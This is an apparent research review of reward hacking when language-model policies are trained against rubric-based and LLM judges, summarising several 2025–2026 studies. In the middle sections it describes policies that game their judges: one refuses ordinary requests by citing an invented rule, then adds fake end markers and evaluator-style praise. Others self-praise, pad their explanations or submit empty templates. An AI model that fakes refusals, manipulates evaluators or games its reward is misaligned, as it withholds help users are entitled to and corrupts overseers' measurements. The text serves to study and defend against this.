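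Training raised the share of criteria in the first group that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share in the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, although the panel's rating for safety did not improve. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with how many of these criteria an answer met. The policy seems to have done more damage by making more claims than by becoming less accurate per claim.

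That affects how to read the ratings for factual correctness, because the scale counts errors. An answer with one or two mistakes gets about 5, and one with three or four gets about 3, so an answer that triples in length at the same error rate gets a lower rating. The instructions also told the panel to score a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it favors the original model. The experts had checked only the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, and nobody asked physicians which model's answers they preferred. However, language-model judges usually overrate long answers, so the fact that this panel marked them down so heavily is some evidence of a real problem.

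The effect was weaker on HealthBench questions. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Among questions where the panel had a majority preference both with and without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 57% when judging without the rubric. One likely reason for the smaller decline is that the policy's answers to these questions grew less, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench gives more weight (22.5%) to correctness and to things an answer should avoid, but this can't explain the difference because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the quality ratings don't use them.

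Neither the exploitation rate nor the self-internalization gap can reveal this problem, because both are measured against the rubric. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing until the end, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria against bad behavior or updating the rubric during training, but they tested none of these. Adding a criterion against self-praise worked for He and colleagues, who had already seen that exploit.

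### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), some of them also at Scale AI, tried to make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. A policy can learn an easy way to satisfy a generic criterion such as "well-organized", for example by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, and a fixed rubric rewards that habit at every update. Their training reward ignores a random subset of the criteria, chosen anew at each update. The method scores all answers to the same question in a batch on the same criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with each other.

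The mathematics explains why this might help. For criterion *k*, let *w* be its weight and δ the difference between the answer's mark (1 or 0) and the group's average mark. An answer's lead over its group is then the sum of *w*δ over all criteria. If each criterion has a probability *f* of being left out, the lead becomes random, with

mean = (1 − *f*) × full lead

variance = *f*(1 − *f*) × sum of *w*²δ²

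GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the constant factor in the mean, so on average the method changes little except to add noise. The noise is greatest for answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead by 10 points, one on a single criterion and the other on ten criteria worth a point each. At *f* = 0.5, the variance of the lead is 25 for the first and 2.5 for the second. The noise should slow the learning of narrow exploits more than that of broad improvements, but it would also slow the learning of a single important fact. Yang, Guo and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

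They trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the outside evaluator. They tested the policies on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives Claude's scores in percent. The last three columns are averages over updates 400 to 600, after the scores without dropout had begun to fall.

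| Policy | Test | Best checkpoint, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

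Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In every row, the best checkpoint without dropout beats the late scores with dropout, by about 10 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy on ResearchQA. A developer who could tell when to stop training would therefore gain more from stopping than from dropout, but finding that point takes an outside evaluator or a warning sign like the self-internalization gap. Dropout is most useful to a developer who has neither. For the largest policy on HealthBench-Hard, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none (27.7 against 28.2). Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most was also worse, at 27.0.

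The gains on HealthBench-Hard may be due to chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but Yang, Guo and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. The run reported in the table averaged 26.2, while the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The gains on ResearchQA are more convincing because they are generally larger and appear in all six comparisons.

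A variant called Block Dropout deals with criteria that repeat each other. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. The paper reports gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in every comparison. The largest gain comes from the second pair of runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. In the first pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

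Dropout can't fix a rubric's omissions, because removing criteria doesn't penalize errors that none of them mentions. Both tests also score answers with rubrics, so they would not reveal the decline that the panel saw when it judged answers without one.

### Generated rubrics under attack

Language models wrote the rubrics in these training runs, and such rubrics can contain mistakes as well as gaps. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. One task is to give a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients.

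A Claude Sonnet model wrote the rubric for this question. One criterion gave full credit for the answer 0.0% on the grounds that no trials existed, which confuses a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect. A second model, which could see the rubric, answered 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer, which explained that the evidence gives no such probability, scored 36. The judge had applied the rubric correctly, so a stronger judge would not have helped.

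Qin and colleagues tested eleven models as rubric writers on 150 of the tasks. They counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Claude Opus 5 decided which answers were dishonest by checking them against a prepared list of what the evidence does and does not allow. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

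On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the prepared lists were never exploited on these tasks, which shows that the same judge could resist the attacks when the rubric was right. But a model writing rubrics for training has no such list. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their rates on the 45 tasks from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%.

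The rates depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, the exploitation rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 was the judge, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Also, no policy was trained on these rubrics. The attacking model could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to discover from its rewards which answers score well, though it gets many more attempts.

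A developer can also attack a rubric before training and fix the flaws this exposes. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a system that automates this process. In one of its examples, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

In each round, an attacking model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality check, done without the rubric, confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

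Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a model ranked 70.1% of the pairs correctly, averaged over nine test sets. RubricArmor's ranked 77.1% correctly, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria. Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out flawed answers.

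They then trained three policies on 2,000 everyday questions, using rubrics from each method. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 28.9 before training, 29.6 after training with directly written rubrics, 30.8 with the best competing method and 32.2 with RubricArmor. Policies trained with RubricArmor also led on every benchmark score that corrects for length or style, which is encouraging because answers grew so much longer in Scale AI's medical runs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking. Tracking the training reward and an outside evaluator's score throughout a run would give more direct evidence.

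The main weakness of the design is that the same model writes the rubric, attacks it, confirms the defects and repairs them. A model that treats the absence of trials as a probability of zero might make that mistake in all four roles. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not test RubricArmor on the tasks in ImpossibleRubrics.

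## Judges that reason before scoring

In the medical and science runs, judges often credited a criterion after little more than checking that the answer was on topic. An obvious remedy is to have the judge write out an analysis before scoring. Static tests favor this approach. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning on RewardBench, a standard set of judging tasks, and concluded that reasoning made them better judges.

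*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, 2026) tested whether the advantage of reasoning judges carries over to training. Policies trained against these judges earned very high scores from an outside evaluator, and two of the policies rivalled leading commercial models on a public benchmark. However, the high scores came from deceptive outputs, most of which refused ordinary requests and led the judge to accept the refusal as correct.

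### Judges trained to imitate a larger model

The experiment follows the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" model replaces human raters. The gold model was GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model that was also the strong judge in the medical rubric runs. It reasoned at length about answers to a wide range of user requests and scored each answer from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because users can read its reasoning.

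They used about 164,000 of these scored answers to train smaller judges, all based on Qwen3 models. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges went up to only 8 billion parameters because they cost more to train and run. They first learned to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning along with its scores, a method called distillation. GRPO then rewarded them for scores close to GPT-OSS-120B's:

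judge's reward = 1 − (judge's score − GPT-OSS-120B's score)² ÷ 81

A judge that gives a 6 where GPT-OSS-120B gave a 9 receives a reward of 0.89, and one that fails to produce a valid score receives −1. This second training stage mainly reduced the share of malformed outputs, such as those that never stopped, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B were then trained as policies against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 updates. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Both the training judge and GPT-OSS-120B scored each policy's answers to 1,000 requests kept out of training.

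In preliminary runs, policies started writing text meant to manipulate the judge, so Liu and colleagues added a rule to the judge's prompt that any output crafted to win a high score should count as very poor. They also put markers around the policy's text so the judge could tell where it began and ended.

### Judges that give only a score

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge was severely hacking its reward by the end of training. Most of these policies reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. Larger judges generally led to a higher peak and a later fall, much as Gao and colleagues had found for larger reward models, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall.

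Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with that largest judge. One was a KL penalty, which is meant to limit drift but had given Gao and colleagues no lasting benefit. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and GPT-OSS-120B's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

The other remedy was to give the judge a rubric for each request, written by GPT-OSS-120B, both during the judge's own training and when it scored the policies. The rubrics brought the judge's scores on fixed answers closer to GPT-OSS-120B's, but the policies still exploited the judge. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-OSS-120B by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Rubrics raised alpha from 41.7 to 60.9 for the original 14-billion-parameter model and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the fine-tuned judge.

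### High scores for refusing

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, by contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising along with the training judge's. The rise was slow until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 updates and then became steep. Only the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge did not produce this pattern. Scores for the policies trained with it eventually declined, though they peaked higher and fell less than scores for policies trained with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

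Liu and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to hack its reward, although GPT-OSS-120B's scores suggested that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges had solved this problem. In one published example, the user asked for a short essay on habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing a rule against writing such texts. It then wrote a line suggesting that its response was over, followed by comments that sounded like an evaluator's and praised the refusal. Next, it added the text of the supposed rule, which it had invented to fit this request, and more assurances that refusing was right. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 cases that Liu and colleagues inspected.

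In its reasoning about the essay, GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rule as real, concluded that the refusal complied with it, noted that the output contained nothing adversarial, and gave it a 9.

A judge of general helpfulness has to score some refusals highly, since refusing is the right response to a dangerous request. A policy can therefore earn top scores with no useful content if the judge treats the request as forbidden by a rule. Here the only evidence for the rule came from the policy. The assurances resemble the self-praise in the instruction-following runs, where adding a criterion against self-praise reportedly solved the problem.

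Liu and colleagues tried a similar repair on GPT-OSS-120B. They changed the format, content and structure of its prompt, described the exploit in it, and put further rules in the system message, which the model should give priority. OpenAI had also trained the model to resist prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the text a model is processing. Liu and colleagues report that the model still missed the exploit after several such attempts, but they give no success rates for the individual prompts.

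The sudden rise in scores could have served as a warning. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes training a policy to propose scientific ideas. The reward stayed near zero for six passes through the data, then climbed sharply and settled near its maximum. The policy had learned to submit an empty template. The judge, which could see the real paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea and gave the policy credit for it. The researchers discovered this by reading outputs that had received the full reward. A sharp rise is a reason to read outputs, but it doesn't prove an exploit, because it can also mean that the policy has learned something useful. In Liu and colleagues' runs, counting refusals would probably have been enough to reveal the problem.

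### A public benchmark with a different judge

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge other than GPT-OSS-120B and those trained to imitate it would also accept such outputs. If not, developers could protect themselves by choosing another evaluator. The researchers used GPT-4.1, one of the two default judges for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The baseline is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the benchmark's 250 creative-writing requests and OpenAI's o3-mini for its 500 hard prompts in areas such as software and mathematics.

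The table gives scores in percent, where 50 means equal to the baseline. "Adjusted" scores include a statistical correction for style, such as length and formatting. One of the two Llama policies trained with the judge described above, and the other with a judge that compared pairs of answers.

| Model | Creative writing, adjusted | Creative writing, raw | Hard prompts, adjusted | Hard prompts, raw |
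|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 92.4 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise judge | 90.8 | 99.2 | 86.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scoring judge | 89.6 | 85.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 85.2 | 88.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 78.6 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 13.8 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 12.5 |

By these scores, an 8-billion-parameter policy writes nearly as well as o3 and better than GPT-4.1, the model that judged it. Meta's much larger and newer Llama 4 Maverick scored only 13.8% on creative writing. Anyone who knew the policy's size would suspect an error, but a similar score from a new frontier model would seem plausible.

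The transfer had limits. With the scoring judge, the Llama policy reached only 39.1% on hard prompts, where a refusal may be less plausible, though the two sets have different baselines, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The policies based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same developer, so they may share weaknesses that judges from other companies lack.

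### Comparing pairs of answers

*UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, argues that comparing two answers instead of scoring each one reduces exploits such as padding, and that written reasoning makes the judge more robust. Liu and colleagues' pairwise judge compared answers and wrote out its reasoning, but the policy trained with it was the more successful at deception on Arena-Hard.

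They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to choose the better of two answers, again using GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts as ground truth. The reasoning version matched those verdicts on 94.8% of fixed pairs, and the non-reasoning version on 90.0%. In training, the policy wrote eight answers to each request, and each answer's reward was the share of the other seven it beat.

If the judge picks one winner per pair, these rewards always average one half, because every win for one answer is a loss for another. (The paper gives the average as zero, which is true only after GRPO subtracts the mean.) The average training reward therefore can't show whether the policy is improving or hacking its reward. Liu and colleagues tracked how often the policy beat GPT-4o, according to the training judge and according to GPT-OSS-120B. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge hacked its reward severely, while the one trained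 with the reasoning judge came to score very high with GPT-OSS-120B.

The second policy exploited the judge's comparison of two answers. It inserted false signs that the text had ended, repeatedly praised its own answer, and restated the user's request with extra requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, so it marked down the other answer for ignoring them. The same trick could fool a judge that scores one answer at a time, but in a comparison it both raises the policy's answer and lowers the other one. The method worked on hard prompts as well as on creative writing.

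*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar problem with simpler comparisons. In a preliminary experiment, a policy hacked the reward faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it assessed each one separately, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Pairwise judging lets small differences in the judge's preferences affect the reward, which speeds up training toward whatever the judge prefers, including its biases.

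Comparing answers in pairs is also slow. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and Liu and colleagues' pairwise training took about six times as long as training with scores, so they tried only one policy. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a model for Indian languages with fewer comparisons. The developers arranged 16 answers in a ring and compared only neighbors, which takes 16 comparisons instead of 120. Each answer appeared once in first place and once in second, to cancel any position bias. They evaluated the policy after only 20 steps to limit its drift, even though later checkpoints scored higher with the judge.

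### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues varied how they trained their scoring judges to find out what made the reasoning judges different. For each judge, the table shows how well it agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on fixed answers and how GPT-OSS-120B's scores for policies changed as they trained against that judge. "RL only" means the judge learned to reason through GRPO alone, without copying GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning.

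| Judge | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120B's scores in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, RL only | 85.1 | Never became high, despite high training rewards |
| 8B, reasoning, RL only | 86.0 | Never became high, despite high training rewards |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking more severe than at medium effort |
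| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than at low effort, worse than at high |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Rose to a very high level |
| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Rose to a very high level |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed most with GPT-OSS-120B, so a developer choosing by agreement would have picked it, but the policies trained with it failed by GPT-OSS-120B's standard. The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge had lower agreement, 85.9, and its policies rose to the top of GPT-OSS-120B's scale. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained by RL alone had very slightly higher agreement than the distilled judge, yet its policies did much worse.

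Effort refers to how long GPT-OSS-120B reasoned when producing the training examples. The distilled judges learned the same pattern, averaging 43 tokens of reasoning at low effort, 200 at medium and 982 at high. Liu and colleagues conclude that high reasoning effort and access to the gold model's reasoning are both essential for training strong policies. *RRC* (2026), which presents a method for turning a judge's rankings into rewards, also reports better training results when the judge uses more computation per verdict.

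But Liu and colleagues count a policy as strong if GPT-OSS-120B scores it highly, and the highest scores went to refusals. Shared weaknesses could also explain their results. A judge that copies GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning in detail may also copy its weaknesses, including a readiness to accept an invented rule, so a policy that learns to fool the judge would also fool GPT-OSS-120B. A judge trained only on the scores would develop different weaknesses, and GPT-OSS-120B would detect when a policy exploits them. The gains from distillation and longer reasoning might then reflect how similar the two judges are much more than the quality of the answers.

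Another result fits this explanation. When Liu and colleagues used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without fine-tuning it on GPT-OSS-120B's data, the rewards it gave the policy rose quickly, but the scores from GPT-OSS-120B improved only a little. Separating the two explanations would require scoring all these policies with human raters or with a judge that the refusals don't fool.

### When direct verdicts trained better policies

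*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a closely related experiment on creative writing, with nearly the opposite result. The gold model was a Qwen3-32B fine-tuned to predict which of two stories received more votes on Reddit. It gave its verdict without written reasoning and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce its verdicts, some through supervised training to answer directly and others through GRPO to reason first.

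The reasoning judges were more accurate than the direct judges on fixed pairs at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then trained policies with online DPO, in which the judge picks the better of two fresh answers and the update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the other. The gold model rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating. The lead averaged 126 points, which means winning about 67% of the time on the usual Elo scale. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

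Training a judge for longer could make it a worse source of rewards. One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate on fixed pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

The two studies are easier to reconcile if a judge's success depends on how similar it is to the gold model. In each study, the judges that worked most like the gold model did best. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges had no gold-model reasoning to learn from, so they resemble Liu and colleagues' RL-only judges, which also did badly. Raychev and colleagues note that similarity may explain their own results, since the gold model and the direct judges may share preferences unrelated to what people like. The studies also differ in their tasks and training algorithms, so similarity is only one possible explanation.

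Raychev and colleagues ran a small check in which another model, Qwen3-235B, compared the best stories from two of the eight pairs of runs. Policies trained with direct judges won 42 of 80 comparisons. They call this result inconclusive, but based on the gold model's ratings, these policies should have won about three-quarters of the time, and the upper end of the 95% interval around the observed rate is only 63%. Much of the advantage therefore seems specific to the gold model. In one of the two pairs, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the direct judge began with the same line, and that policy won only 17 of 40 comparisons.

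The experiment also varied β, the DPO setting that controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point, much like the weight on a KL penalty. With a direct judge, the policy's highest rating from the gold model was about 380 at β = 0.1, the tightest setting, and 1,122 at β = 0.002, the loosest. Over the period measured, holding the policy back prevented more improvement than it preserved, at least according to the gold model's ratings.

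### Finding an evaluator that the exploit does not fool

GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat of Liu and colleagues' experiment with newer judges, or human scores for the policies that learned to refuse. A person who asked for an essay would be unlikely to give a refusal full marks, but it is unknown whether the judges of late 2026 would. Researchers do use newer models to grade ordinary policies on the same benchmark. In *QUBRIC* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Arena-Hard answers from policies trained with three different judges and found their quality comparable, but none of those policies was known to use the exploit.

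Other researchers still rely on GPT-OSS-120B, the evaluator that failed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), published six months after Liu and colleagues' paper, trains small policies with two judges and uses GPT-OSS-120B as the only outside grader. One of the training judges, GPT-OSS-20B, is a smaller model from the same family. The policies may never have found an exploit like the refusals, but if they did, the reported scores might not reveal it.

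People have checked judge-trained policies on a small scale. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), human raters compared a trained policy with its starting version without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of cases and the starting version in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. Four language-model judges also favored the trained policy, with win rates between 56.7% and 62.0%. The human raters were not experts, but their verdicts make it unlikely that the gains came from deceiving the judges.

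People can also check the evaluator itself. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers who had not seen the judge's scores rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from policies in training. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 compared with 0.81). The study concerns harm, not quality, but the same check on 150 of the refusals would have exposed GPT-OSS-120B's error.

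Liu and colleagues recommend combining several judges, training judges on adversarial outputs, and updating prompts and rubrics as training proceeds. Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Zhou tried taking the lower of two judges' scores for a policy trained on grade-school mathematics. In the two hacked runs where Zhou measured this, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 32% to 54% in one and 61% in the other. Zhou argues that this happened because both judges saw the policy's answer while assessing it, so adding more judges that also see the answer would not help.

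Updating the judge during training is a newer idea. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) presents Dynalize, in which a small, fast model judges every output while a larger one searches for signs of hacking. The search doesn't slow training, so the larger model can be much more capable than the judge. The paper tests Dynalize on counseling and creative writing, and uses a falling benchmark score to detect hacking. This test would miss any exploit that also raises the benchmark score, as the refusals did on Arena-Hard.

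## Which verifier errors a policy learns to exploit

Every outside evaluator in the cases so far, except the answer keys, could be wrong, as GPT-OSS-120B was about the refusals. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by choosing a task where a program can compute the true quality of every output. They built seven faulty versions of the grader, each with one known defect, and trained a policy against each. Their results show which defects the policy exploited and how well a test of the verifier alone could have predicted this.

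### Explaining an access decision

The task comes from access control, where software allows or blocks requests, such as an AI agent's attempt to send an email. The policy receives a request, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the destination, the user's login level and the number of earlier violations. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can work out the decision for every possible request.

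In an invented example, an intern tries to send a message containing passwords to a public website, and the only rule blocks messages that have both of those features. Together they guarantee a block whatever the other eight features are, but neither is enough alone. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a set of features a minimal sufficient reason, and their program finds every such set for each decision.

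The true reward compares the features an explanation cites with these sets. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason, and recall is the share of one such reason's features that the explanation cites. The reward is the F1 score of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. In the example, an explanation that cites the passwords and the public website scores 1. One that cites only the passwords has a recall of 0.5 and scores 0.67. One that cites both features and six irrelevant ones has a precision of 0.25 and scores 0.40.

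One of the faulty verifiers, the sufficiency proxy, measures only how far the cited features guarantee the decision. It gives the maximum score to the explanation with six irrelevant features and a lower score to the one that cites only the passwords, so it ranks the two in the wrong order.

### Selection error

Before training anything, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier makes such reversals. Their measure, selection error, is the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two outputs higher, with a tie counting as half an error.

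A verifier's selection error can differ greatly from the average size of its errors. A verifier that scores every explanation 0.3 too low has an average error of 0.3 but a selection error of zero. This constant offset does no harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. Another verifier might swap the scores of two explanations whose true scores are 0.50 and 0.55. Its average error is 0.05, but its selection error on this pair is 1, and training would reinforce the worse explanation.

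For the audit, the researchers prepared six kinds of explanation for each of 60 requests. One kind was correct, one gave half the reason, and one cited every feature. The other three gave only the decision, the wrong decision, or irrelevant features.

| Verifier | Defect | Average error | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | 0.629 | 0.504 |
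| Sufficiency proxy | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Recall only | Measures recall without precision | 0.090 | 0.132 |
| Random noise, 5% | Misreads whether the explanation cites a feature, with this probability for each feature | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Random noise, 15% | The same | 0.156 | 0.143 |
| Random noise, 30% | The same | 0.271 | 0.308 |
| Coarse categories | Treats some related features as one | 0.034 | 0.030 |
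| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.057 | 0.042 |

The outcome-only verifier ranks explanations no better than chance. The outdated verifier gets the decision wrong for 10% of all possible requests but rarely reverses the order of two explanations. The seventh verifier, a language-model judge, had a selection error of 0.090 in a separate audit on the training rules.

### Four training outcomes

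Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 150 updates against each verifier, using an algorithm that compares eight answers at a time, as GRPO does. The exact program scored every output but supplied the reward only in control runs. The table gives the policy's true quality on 96 decisions under rules it had not trained on. Before training, the policy scored 0.731 on these decisions. Where the table lists two values, they come from two separate runs.

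| Training verifier | True quality after training | Updates with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 26 |
| Coarse categories | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Random noise, 5% | 0.821 | 0 |
| Random noise, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Random noise, 30% | 0.641 | 0 |
| Outcome only | 0.714 | 137 |
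| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

The policy hacked the sufficiency proxy by citing nearly every feature. In the first run, its proxy score on the test decisions reached 0.940 while its true quality fell to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and had a proxy score of 1.00 and a true score of 0.55. The explanations became slightly shorter during training, so monitoring length would not have revealed the padding. The recall-only verifier, which also does not penalize irrelevant features, led to the same behavior.

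The outcome-only verifier soon stopped providing a useful training signal. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight explanations in a group received the same reward and their advantages were zero.

Random verifier errors weakened the reward signal. A 5% error rate did little harm, but at 15% the verifier misread at least one of the ten features in about 80% of explanations. At 15% and 30%, the policy ended below its starting quality, about as low as the policies that hacked the sufficiency proxy. But the noisy verifiers also gave low scores, so a developer would have known that something was wrong.

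Errors that mostly preserved the ranking did little or no harm. The outdated verifier scored explanations about 0.3 too low by the end of training, but policies trained with it did about as well as the controls.

### Why the language-model judge did no harm

Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to hack the language-model judge, because the judge's scores initially averaged 0.884 while true quality was 0.731. Instead, the policy reached 0.865, almost the same as the controls' average of 0.871.

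The judge, a Claude Haiku model, only listed the features that an explanation cited, and the exact formula turned the list into a score. Padding lowered that score just as it lowered the true reward, and praise or confident wording could raise it only by changing the list. The judge's lists closely matched the program's. The judge overrated the policy's early explanations, but this did no harm, presumably because it overrated good and bad ones alike.

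This is evidence that not every judge is exploitable, and it supports designs like Huawei's, in which a judge extracts a value and a program compares it with the correct one. But it comes from a single run and provides little evidence about judges that decide whether an answer is good.

### Lenient and strict verifiers

Selection error alone does not distinguish hacking from dilution. The recall-only verifier and the one with 15% noise have similar selection errors (0.132 and 0.143), but the policy exploited only the first. The difference is the direction of the errors. The recall-only verifier is lenient, meaning its scores are too high on average, and the noisy one is strict (Arunkumar and colleagues call them optimistic and pessimistic). A lenient verifier can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to learn, while a strict one mostly withholds reward from good outputs.

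Across 13 runs, the loss of true quality relative to the controls roughly followed

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of updates with a learning signal

with β = 1.81 for lenient verifiers and 0.77 for strict ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the actual loss was 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual loss of 0.158. The researchers fitted the formula after these runs, so the close match for sufficiency is not a successful prediction.

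In a repeat of the experiment with different software and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency proxy reduced true quality in all ten comparisons, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trained weights did not explain the gap. Lenient verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, though the size of the difference was very uncertain. The audit can therefore help compare verifiers, but it can't forecast how much quality a policy will lose.

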